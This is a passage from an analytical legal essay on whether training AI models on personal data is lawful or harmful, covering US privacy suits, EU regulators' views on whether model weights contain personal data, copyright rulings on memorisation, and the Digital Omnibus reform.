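Other judges took the same approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* in August 2025, a case about an AI system that takes restaurant orders by phone, and that November in *Valencia v. Invoca*, which concerned software for analysing customer calls, as Farley and Saladrigas (2026) report in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*. But courts remain divided over the two tests. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) also contrasts *Ambriz* with the stricter rules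 on standing after *Popa*. A supplier that could have trained on a call but never did may fall within the wording of the Californian law without injuring the caller in a way that a federal court recognises.

That tension had not ended these cases by late 2026. In August, a federal judge in California allowed the main claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings, to continue. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) says Otter's alleged use of conversations to develop machine-learning models supported treating it as a third-party eavesdropper. But MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found a plausible injury in recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent. So the plaintiffs didn't need to prove that training had injured them separately.

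Federal wiretap law can be less favourable to plaintiffs. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, a caller complained that RingCentral's AI had transcribed and analysed her call to a dental clinic. Farley and Saladrigas report that the judge accepted her standing, because secret listening resembles a traditional invasion of privacy, but dismissed her claim. Federal law exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the judge considered AI analysis essential to the service RingCentral sold. Training a general model on the calls might be harder to describe as essential, since a phone service can work without it.

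Plaintiffs have adapted to these rulings. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent allegedly answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant and kept the conversation to improve its models. The caller sued in a California state court under state law alone, probably because standing requirements there can be less strict. A suit against Granola, another meeting notetaker, alleges that some of its plans use anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other people in the meeting can't opt out.

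Suits about data that a company already holds are closer to Maria's situation, and they have made less progress. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on AI features that could analyse their emails, chats and meetings. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 for lack of standing, because the users had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed or explained how they had suffered concrete harm. They also couldn't seek an order against the features, because they could turn them off. That reason would not apply to Maria, who cannot undo training by changing a setting. The users have since filed an amended complaint.

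*Khan v. Figma* is about training itself. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the suit alleges that Figma, a design software company, changed its terms and then enrolled customers by default in a programme that trains AI on their work. The claims rest largely on contract and related privacy theories. Wiretap law would also be a poor fit for Maria's complaint, because she sent the post to the forum's owner herself, so the owner was not listening in on her conversation with someone else.

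## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Under the GDPR, Maria doesn't have to prove an injury, but someone must be processing her personal data. The forum's owner processed it in 2026, when it trained its model on her post. Suppose the owner erases the post in 2027 but keeps the model. It is then still processing her data only if the model's weights count as personal data.

If a model's weights contain personal data about Maria, storing them is processing her data, so the model's owner needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps the model. Maria can ask what the model contains about her and have that data corrected or erased, subject to the law's usual conditions. Publishing the weights would disclose her data to everyone who downloads them.

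If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR applies to the training but not to the trained model. It applies again only when someone types personal data into a prompt or the model outputs some. Like counting the posts about lupus, training would then process personal data without creating a second, more durable record of it.

### The Hamburg argument

The best-known defence of the second answer is the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from a German state regulator. The argument has five steps:

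1. A model never receives whole texts. A program first cuts them into tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and each token becomes a number.
2. Training adjusts how strongly tokens are related. In some contexts "ller" becomes likely after "Mü", and in others "he" does, which makes the German word for effort. These relations reflect patterns in the whole corpus, and the name itself is not stored anywhere.
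3. Information is personal data only if it relates to a person. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a relation in IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or that person's property. A fragment like "ller" points to nobody, and neither does the likelihood that it follows "Mü".
4. The weights therefore fail the first part of the definition, and it doesn't matter what means anyone has for identifying people.
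5. Extraction attacks don't change this. An output that looks like training data may be a coincidence, and checking it requires the original corpus, which developers rarely publish. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, and an attack on a model may fail on both counts.

The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption. An encrypted file contains the whole original, which the right key restores, but no key can turn a model's weights back into its training corpus.

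Several practical conclusions follow. A company that only stores a language model on its server is not processing personal data. If a chatbot describes someone wrongly, that person can demand that the output be corrected, but not the model. And if a developer trained a model unlawfully, another company may still use it, because only the developer broke the law.

The commissioner concedes that training must comply with the GDPR and that people keep their rights while it goes on. So even the commissioner treats training as an act that needs its own justification, and denies only that the processing of personal data continues in the model's weights.

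The argument from tokens would also imply that the forum's database contains no personal data about Maria. The database stores her post as a string of characters, each of which occurs in other people's posts. The record is about her because of how the characters combine. Similarly, whether a model's weights contain her personal data depends on whether someone can recover information about her from their combination. For most passages this probably isn't possible, and the commissioner's description of general patterns is accurate. The description is wrong for passages a model has memorised, as when Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of a novel from its first few words.

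The argument from effort is better, but it rests on a higher standard of proof than an intruder needs. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection notes that the $200 attack on ChatGPT also took expertise, time and a comparison with nine terabytes of text. Researchers needed that comparison to prove that the model had memorised its training data. An employer who gets Maria's diagnosis from a model could check it against her old posts. Models also copy training text into answers without any effort to extract it.

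### The EDPB's two likelihoods

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for a common position, because the national authorities did not have one. Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, rejects a blanket answer in either direction. The EDPB holds that some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. Its examples include a model trained to imitate one person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

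- that someone could extract personal data about people in the corpus directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In response to the Hamburg point about fragments, the EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, if software can recover that connection.

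The term "insignificant" comes from the same Court of Justice case law that the Hamburg commissioner relies on. The two regulators therefore disagree less about the legal standard than about how hard it is to extract personal data from a model and what to presume about an untested one. The EDPB presumes that a model will probably need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call it anonymous.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood of exposure to be insignificant for *any* person in the corpus. A low average is not enough to show this, since models memorise some posts far more than others. Small probabilities also add up. If each of a million people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, the expected number exposed is 100, and the opinion doesn't settle whether such a model is anonymous.

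The model's owner has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data it didn't need, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. They should also consider audits and tests against attacks such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. Ideally the records also give the ratio of training data to parameters, which affects how much the model could have memorised. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT passed the standard test but then failed a new one.

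Output filters can lower the second likelihood but may do nothing about the first, because the assessment has to consider people with direct access to the weights. A model that only employees can access may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. If the regulator finds the documentation unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, and Maria would not have to extract anything herself.

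### When the training was unlawful

Suppose the owner had no legal basis for training on the archive. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

If the owner keeps using a model that contains personal data, regulators decide case by case how much the unlawful training affects the later use. If the owner relies on legitimate interest for that use, a regulator weighing the owner's interest against Maria's counts the earlier violation against the owner.

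**Another company uses such a model.** A hospital that licenses the model must itself check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. It should ask, for example, where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks to the people in the data. This contradicts the Hamburg paper, which holds only the developer responsible for the violation.

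If the model is anonymous by the time anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training should not affect its later use. Simply asserting that the model is anonymous isn't enough.

The last scenario appears to reward developers who break the law but leave no personal data in the model, contrary to the FTC's reasoning that companies should not profit from models built on ill-gotten data. But regulators can still act against the training itself. The measures the EDPB lists for unlawful development include fines, deletion of the dataset and, where proportionate, deletion of the model. The opinion doesn't explain when deleting an anonymous model would be proportionate.

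### One set of weights, several holders

The opinion mostly treats anonymity as a property of the model. The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* makes it depend more on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match codes to people. The Court held that such comments are not automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has, and is reasonably likely to use, means of identifying the people who wrote them.

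The SRB still lost on the point that had started the dispute. It had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments, and argued that it didn't have to if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. According to the EDPB's summary of the ruling in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the duty to name recipients arises when an organisation collects the data, so only the collector's perspective matters. If the forum's owner, when collecting posts, already planned to send coded versions to an outside developer, it would have to tell the members, even if the developer could not identify anyone.

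Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from a Swiss law firm, argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who uses it and who has access to it. On that view, the same model file could be personal data on the owner's server and anonymous on a stranger's laptop, because only the owner has its members' posts and email addresses to compare with the model's outputs.

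The guidelines, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, accept that the answer can vary in this way. They also close several escape routes:

- If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient and indirectly for the holder as well.
- A company that handles data on another's behalf takes on the other's perspective. A cloud provider that hosts the weights for the forum's owner can't call them anonymous because its own staff know nobody on the forum.
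- A contract that forbids extraction is not a legal prohibition. It can support technical measures but can't replace them.
- Regulators may generally assume that people obey the law, but not where there is concrete evidence that they won't. Hackers and rogue employees may have to be considered.

An owner that releases its model's weights therefore can't rely on its own inability to extract a post if some of the people who download them could. This also weakens the Hamburg suggestion that attacks don't count because they may be illegal.

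### What the draft guidelines require of a model

Under the guidelines, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a record unique to one person, link the data to other information about that person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about them from it. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis. Inference matters most for a model because its weights have no separate record for each person.

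Statistics can also reveal personal data. The EDPB imagines a company that publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that five of them form a team whose pay totals €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Denmark's data protection authority, which the Hamburg paper cites in support, had compared a model to a statistical report and concluded that it contains no personal data. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't guarantee that a model contains no personal data.

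The guidelines mention AI models twice in this context. They describe attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models as an advanced way to recover individual records from aggregates. They also say that someone may prompt a model with what they already know about a person to get new information. If the result is specific and meaningful, the model fails the criterion.

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data under test and could not have come from general knowledge. Where nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, the guidelines propose a comparison:

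- D is the original dataset, and A(D) is what the anonymisation process makes of it. For the forum, D is the corpus and A(D) is the trained model.
- D′ is the same dataset without any data relating to Maria, and A(D′) is what the same process makes of that.
- If someone can infer her diagnosis from A(D) but not from A(D′), the inference relies on her data, and A(D) relates to her.

This is nearly the same comparison that underlies counterfactual memorisation and differential privacy, except that it removes everything relating to Maria, including her sister's messages. It is therefore the right test for her case, but the owner could not easily run it.

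If neither tracing nor comparison is possible, under the guidelines the holder can instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large. A model that suggests lupus to anyone who describes joint pain and a rash would pass this test. Its answer about Maria may still be personal data, since it is a statement about her health, but that doesn't make the weights personal data. In the EDPB's own example, someone infers from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, and only the inference is about Connor.

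Unreliable extraction may also fall short of identification. In another example, someone infers salaries from a company's data and has significant confidence that one employee's is right, but can only guess which. The EDPB doesn't count this as identification. A stranger who gets five different illnesses from five prompts about Maria is in a similar position. That changes if one answer keeps returning and the stranger can check it. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so identifying one person is enough for the whole dataset to lose that status.

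Whether a model contains personal data can also change over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money it takes to identify people, and anonymous data becomes personal again once identification is no longer unlikely. It calls periodic reassessment good practice. An owner can retest any model and withdraw one it has kept in-house, but it can't recall copies of published weights, so publishing requires a judgement about future attacks as well as present ones.

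### Regulators and legislators elsewhere

The data protection regulator in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, disagreed with Hamburg about three months later. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports the regulator's view that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, and that a provider therefore has to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output.

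France's data protection authority, the CNIL, follows the EDPB and has done more work on testing. In guidance from July 2025, it expects a developer that trained a model on personal data to analyse whether the model is anonymous, normally by attacking it, and to document the result. It also accepts that a chatbot built on a model that is not anonymous may fall outside the GDPR if measures such as strict access limits and filters make it unlikely enough that users will obtain personal data. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners, including the national cybersecurity agency, announced PANAME, an 18-month project to build a software library for such tests. Common tools would help because developers can't apply the "insignificant" standard consistently if they each measure something different.

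The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also puts the burden of proof on developers. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, it told them they can't avoid their obligations by treating a model as anonymous unless they can demonstrate that nobody in it is identifiable. It also wants them to design systems in which a particular person's data can be found at every stage, including inside the model, though nobody can yet do this reliably for the weights.

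On 8 October 2026 the ICO set out expectations for developers of generative models. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists models and personal data as one of the five topics, and finds British and EU guidance broadly aligned. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes. The ICO requires developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, be transparent about it, let people exercise their rights and show safeguards that materially reduce risk. It also warned that reports increasingly show that people can extract training data. But Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, notes that the regulator accepts that nobody has settled how to remove a person's details from a model already trained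 on them. A promise to let people exercise their rights therefore gives them less protection for data in a model's weights than for data in the training corpus.

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting personal information. On its face, this is stricter than the EDPB's test, because it covers any system with that capability and sets no threshold of likelihood. The amendment would help Maria less than it seems to, because the law excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves.

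| Authority or law | Do weights contain personal data? | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2023 | No | Comply while processing the data that goes into the model |
| Hamburg, 2024 | No | Comply in training, and for inputs and outputs |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2024 | They may | Assess what outsiders could obtain |
| EDPB, 2024 and 2026 | Depends on the model and, in the 2026 draft, on the holder | Show that extraction is insignificantly likely |
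| France, 2025 | Depends on the model | Test the model and document the result |
| UK, 2024–2026 | They may | Demonstrate any claim of anonymity |
| California, 2025 | Yes, if the system can output it | Treat it like other personal information |

Since 2024, authorities have tended to move away from Hamburg's categorical answer. None of those that rejected it has adopted the opposite rule, that every model trained on personal data contains some. The EU is unlikely to settle the question soon by redefining personal data, because the member states want to keep the current definition.

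### Whether weights hold a copy

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, and two of them gave different answers within a week in November 2025.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich considered the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics largely word for word. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense. Although the parameters were only numbers expressing probabilities, the court reasoned that a work can be stored in a form that people perceive only with technical help. This reasoning is close to the EDPB's answer to the argument from tokens. The ruling was open to appeal.

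In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that the model was not one because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

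The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because both are compatible with the evidence that models memorise only some of their training data. In the Munich case, the model reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple questions, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the weights did not store the photographs. An appeal court could still decide that a model that learned from a work counts as a copy regardless of what it stored, or that a work memorised in numerical form never counts as one.

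The parallel with copyright has limits for Maria. Copyright protects the wording of her post, so a model that can't reproduce her sentences holds no copy of it. Data protection covers information, so that model could still contain her personal data if it can state in other words that she has lupus. Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it, whereas a copy remains a copy whoever has it.

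### Maria's post under the EDPB's test

Suppose Maria complains, and the owner replies that its model is anonymous. The regulator first asks what the model is for. If the owner built it to answer questions about members by name, the regulator rejects that claim at once.

How easily Maria can be identified depends on who reads the model's output. The owner can match any passage of hers that the model produces to her account, as long as it keeps the post with her username and email address. A stranger has to work from clues in the text, such as her town and her illness. This protects her less than it did in 2024, because AI agents can now identify many pseudonymous writers for a few dollars each.

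The regulator then considers how likely it is that anyone could extract the post from the model, which depends on how the owner trained it.

If Maria's post appeared once in a web-sized corpus and the model trained on it once, the likelihood of extracting her data is probably insignificant, unless the post is one of the unusual ones that models memorise more easily. The model may still not be anonymous, because details about other people that were copied many times may be extractable. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but this would do little for Maria, because her rights to access and erasure cover only data about her.

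If the owner fine-tuned a finished model with ten passes over its own small archive, it would have a hard time showing that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model is insignificant. It would need to test the model with members' own posts and several kinds of prompt. If it published the weights, it would also have to consider attackers with unlimited attempts. If the owner has no convincing tests, the regulator can find that it breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever seen Maria's words in an answer.

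Training with a strong guarantee of differential privacy comes close to proving that the with-and-without comparison would favour the owner, but only for the unit the guarantee protects. If it covers single sequences and ten members quoted Maria's post, the owner still has to address the quotations.

Her request for erasure complicates the test, because the owner needs the post to check whether the model can repeat it. Once the owner has deleted every copy, it can no longer run the most direct test, and it has also lost the easiest way to connect an output with her account. It is therefore sensible to test the model before deleting the post.

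If the regulator decides that the weights contain Maria's data, her right to erasure extends to them, but unlearning methods are limited in how well they can remove it. The regulator could order retraining or, in a serious case, deletion of the model, after weighing the risk to her against the cost and the number of people affected. If it decides that the model is anonymous, she has no claim over the weights, even if the owner had no right to train on her post. She can still challenge the training itself, and the owner must then show what entitled it to train on a post from 2014.

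## Training on data a company already holds

The forum's owner has stored Maria's post since 2014, so training a model on it in 2026 changes only how the owner uses it. Under the GDPR, the training must be compatible with the purpose for which the owner collected the post, and the owner needs a legal basis for it.

### Compatibility with the original purpose

Purpose limitation doesn't forbid every new use. When a company wants to reuse data without consent, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider, among other things:

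- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it concerns health or another sensitive subject
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

A model that helps members find old answers on the forum is closely linked to Maria's reason for posting, unlike a general chatbot that the owner sells to other companies. The sensitivity of her diagnosis counts against both projects. The consequences for her depend partly on how much of her post the model memorises, so the owner can strengthen its case by removing quoted copies or training with differential privacy. The article doesn't rank these factors, and two regulators could reasonably disagree about the same model.

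Even if the purpose is compatible, the owner has to tell Maria about it before training starts. The owner has her email address, so it can't easily claim that telling her is impractical.

### The legitimate-interest test

Companies that train without consent usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, set out the three conditions a company has to meet:

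1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant may qualify.
2. It needs to process the personal data to pursue that interest. The company fails this condition if something less intrusive, such as synthetic data, would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't override the company's interest. This balancing takes account of the effects on them and of what they could reasonably expect.

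The owner can justify storing the post because the forum couldn't show its old discussions otherwise. That reason doesn't extend to training, since the forum ran for twelve years without a model. The owner has to repeat all three steps for training, and could fail them even if storage passed. Extra safeguards can tip the balance in the owner's favour, but measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra.

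### Meta's public posts

In 2024, Meta planned to train AI models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, complained in 11 countries, and Meta paused the project that June, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*. A 2025 notice on Ísland.is, Iceland's public services website, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data*, links the delay to comments from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's main regulator in the EU.

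Over the following year, Meta worked with the DPC and other authorities on safeguards. The law firm Freshfields (2025) mentions a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, using adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions, however old.

Four days earlier, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne had refused a German consumer organisation's application for an injunction. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), summarises the reasons:

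- Developing and marketing an AI assistant can be a legitimate interest. The court pointed out that the EU's AI Act itself refers to the huge amounts of data that training needs.
- Meta had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and credibly showed that they were not equally suitable.
- It removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and it let users object before the training started.
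- The posts were already public, so it would be less serious if a model later reproduced one.
- Users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, because Facebook had told them about its plans by then.

The point about public posts depends on their staying public, but a model can still repeat a post after the user deletes it. Removing names also does little to protect someone if other details in a post identify them.

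The court's reasoning about what users expect covers only recent posts, but the court let Meta train on old ones too, so expectations can't have been decisive. The court also suggested that a company may not need to be as explicit with users if it trains a model to improve the service they already use. That would help a forum owner building a better search function more than one building a chatbot to sell.

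The court also rejected the consumer organisation's argument that Meta would process health data without the required explicit consent. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), the ruling is final. But the court made it in urgent proceedings, after only a summary examination, so other courts may still decide differently. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig refused a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI because it saw no urgency, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

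Objecting to training is much less effective after it has happened. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) told users that a late objection applies only to future training, because nobody can remove their data's influence from a model already trained on it. By contrast, someone who objects late to a company storing a post can still get it deleted from the database.

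The same authority denies that language models contain personal data. The two positions are compatible, since a post can influence the weights without leaving any information about its writer in them. Together, though, they mean that if a user objects too late, nobody can reverse the effect of their posts on the model and, in the commissioner's view, the model contains no personal data to erase. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta had treated 27 May as a deadline for objections, although the GDPR lets people object at any time.

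### What users expect and what they want

Forbrukerrådet also argued that people who had posted earlier could not reasonably have expected AI training. This is convincing for a post from 2014.

In 2025 noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. As noyb (2025) reports, 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women). About 73% had heard of the plans, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered seeing Meta's in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them.

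noyb, which sponsored the survey, had a stake in the result because it had already sent Meta a legal warning and was considering a class action. The headline figure measures what people want, but the legal balancing test concerns what they can reasonably expect, and people can expect things they don't want. The survey partly helps Meta, because most users knew about the plans. But hearing about them in 2025 can't change what someone expected when posting ten years earlier.

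The draft guidelines limit how far a company can create expectations by announcing its plans. The EDPB accepts that what people are told is relevant, but says that fulfilling the duty to inform them isn't enough by itself to create an expectation. It also accepts that people may now know that others can reuse what they publish online, but not that they expect reuse for every purpose and every type of data.

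The survey's 7% is more relevant to another part of the balancing test. The EDPB recognises a person's interest in keeping control of their data, which may suffer when someone uses it for training against that person's wishes. This interest is close to the claim about permission that philosophers dispute, but the legal test treats it as one interest among several, and a company with a strong case can outweigh it.

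### Grok and ChatGPT

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, trained its chatbot Grok on users' public posts. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop this. X agreed to suspend training on personal data in EU users' posts that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The commitment restricted training, but X could still display the posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully.

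Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The case is less useful for separating the harm of training from the harm of collection, because OpenAI had gathered much of its data from the web to train on.

### Private messages and the people who wrote them

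Some companies now offer AI agents that users can connect to their email and messaging accounts. The Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) covers what data these agents can read and what companies do with that data afterwards.

Several companies had planned to train models on data that such tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after discussions with the DPC. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. It also raised concerns about the agents' access, which it described as unprecedented in scale, but did not announce an end to it. An agent may therefore still read messages that its developer may not train on. The DPC doesn't explicitly describe access and training as separate interferences,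 but its position makes little sense unless training adds to the intrusion.

Training on data a company already holds might be a distinct harm to people who merely wrote to one of its users. Suppose Maria emails her brother about a new treatment, and he connects an agent to his mailbox to summarise his messages. He can disconnect the agent he chose, but Maria had no say in that choice and probably doesn't know about it, so she can't object. The agent's access at least helps her brother handle messages she meant him to read, whereas training on her email would serve the developer, with which she may have no relationship.

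A right to object works badly for people in her position. The HmbBfDI described a similar gap in Meta's system, where a user's objection doesn't cover photos or posts about that user on other people's accounts. The sender of a private message also lacks the warning that comes with posting in public. A company that trains on someone's inbox can't use the argument that helped Meta in Cologne, that anyone could already read the posts.

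The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) legal view is untested in this dispute, because its statement is not a court ruling and the companies gave their commitments voluntarily. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC describes its supervision as a way to influence products before they start processing data. Early supervision is particularly valuable for training, because it may be impossible to remove the messages from a model once it has been trained.

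The DPC also told the companies that they may not train on sensitive data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several made commitments on this, though discussions continue.

### When collection and training share a purpose

A company that scrapes the forum to build a model intends to train from the start, so Maria can't complain that it collected her post for one purpose and used it for another. She can still object that she published the post for a different reason. Under the draft guidelines, that objection counts in the balancing test, as part of her interest in keeping control of her data.

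The EDPB says expressly that its guidelines cover data from outside a company and not the company's own data, but some of its examples show how the two situations differ. The EDPB considers that users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their posts if the platform allows scraping and tells them about it, but not if it forbids scraping and blocks automated programs. Maria's expectations about outside developers may therefore depend on the forum's rules, while her expectations about the forum's owner depend on what it told her and why she joined.

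Informing people is also harder for a scraper. In one EDPB example, a developer collects posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, from social media pages and discussion forums. The EDPB accepts that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort and that a public notice and other safeguards can be enough. In another example, a developer collects two years of posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. The forum's owner is in a position much closer to the second developer's, at least for members whose email addresses still work.

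The law can treat collection and training separately even when the data is scraped. If one company collects the data and another trains on it, each is in principle responsible for its own processing. The separation is harder to see when one company does both. The EDPB says that a main consequence of scraping for generative AI is that personal data can't easily be deleted once the model is trained. Strictly, this difficulty is a consequence of training, since a company can delete scraped text from a database. But it is reasonable to attribute the difficulty to scraping when the company scrapes only to train.

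The guidelines also describe a project that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public themselves, avoids copyrighted material unless the rights holders have left it open to data mining, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. By contrast, a company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no extra measures can't rely on legitimate interest. Both companies scrape, but they differ in what they collect and in what they do to make later misuse less likely. The consultation on the draft EDPB guidelines closed on 30 October 2026.

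### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to answer this question for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of reforms. Its Article 88c would have recognised legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI, subject to specific safeguards.

Member states' governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, removed the article from their draft in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But Tar and Newman (2026) reported that a recital in a draft of 21 May again suggested that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. A recital is an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own. By September a leaked draft contained a full article, now numbered 88bis, and the Council adopted its position with that article on 21 October.

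Article 88bis, like the Commission's article, names legitimate interest as a legal basis, and the existing balancing test still applies. KIberblick reports that the Council's text also requires safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The Commission's version would have given people an unconditional right to object, but under Article 21 a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests.

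The Council's text has a narrower exception for health data and other sensitive information. It covers such data only when its presence in a corpus is incidental and residual, so companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds sensitive data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

This exception might not help the forum's owner. Patients use the forum to discuss their illnesses, so most of its content is health data, and the owner could hardly call Maria's diagnosis incidental. The exception suits a developer training on general web text that happens to include some medical posts.

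### Legal certainty or expropriation

Supporters mainly argue that companies need clear rules. In IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*, business and consumer associations from across Europe criticised the draft that mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital. They warned that national authorities would interpret it in different ways, and that small companies would face long, expensive and uncertain assessments. According to White, Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne, whose government led the Council negotiations, said the reforms would reduce compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) is by commentators who had also recommended adopting Article 88c.

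The new article may give the associations less certainty than they hope. It would confirm that AI development *can* rest on legitimate interest, which the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept, but each company would still need an expensive assessment to determine whether it passes the balancing test. The associations also object to the rules on sensitive data. They think that requiring companies to search for such data to delete it creates paperwork without a matching benefit for the people concerned.

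In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. He objects that companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers. noyb goes too far in saying that processing for AI would automatically be lawful, because the balancing test remains. Teachers' unions make a more careful case in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), written about the leaked September draft. They fear that recognising AI development in the law will create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance against students and teachers. They also object that companies could use school data far beyond the educational purposes schools collected it for.

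The word "expropriation" suggests that companies take something of value, whether or not a model leaks personal data. An objection on those grounds is therefore closer to the one about forced contribution than to one about exposure, and it shares the weakness of not being specific to personal data.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, criticised the reform in a paper for the Swedish law firm Lawgent. According to Lawgent's summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he argues that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions made with AI. He objects to exceptions in the AI Act that loosen purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data, because he thinks people need those protections most in this setting. He welcomes the withdrawal of a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue.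 His main concern is what weaker rules would let companies and states do to people, and that concern applies whether or not training is a harm in itself.

### The split in Parliament

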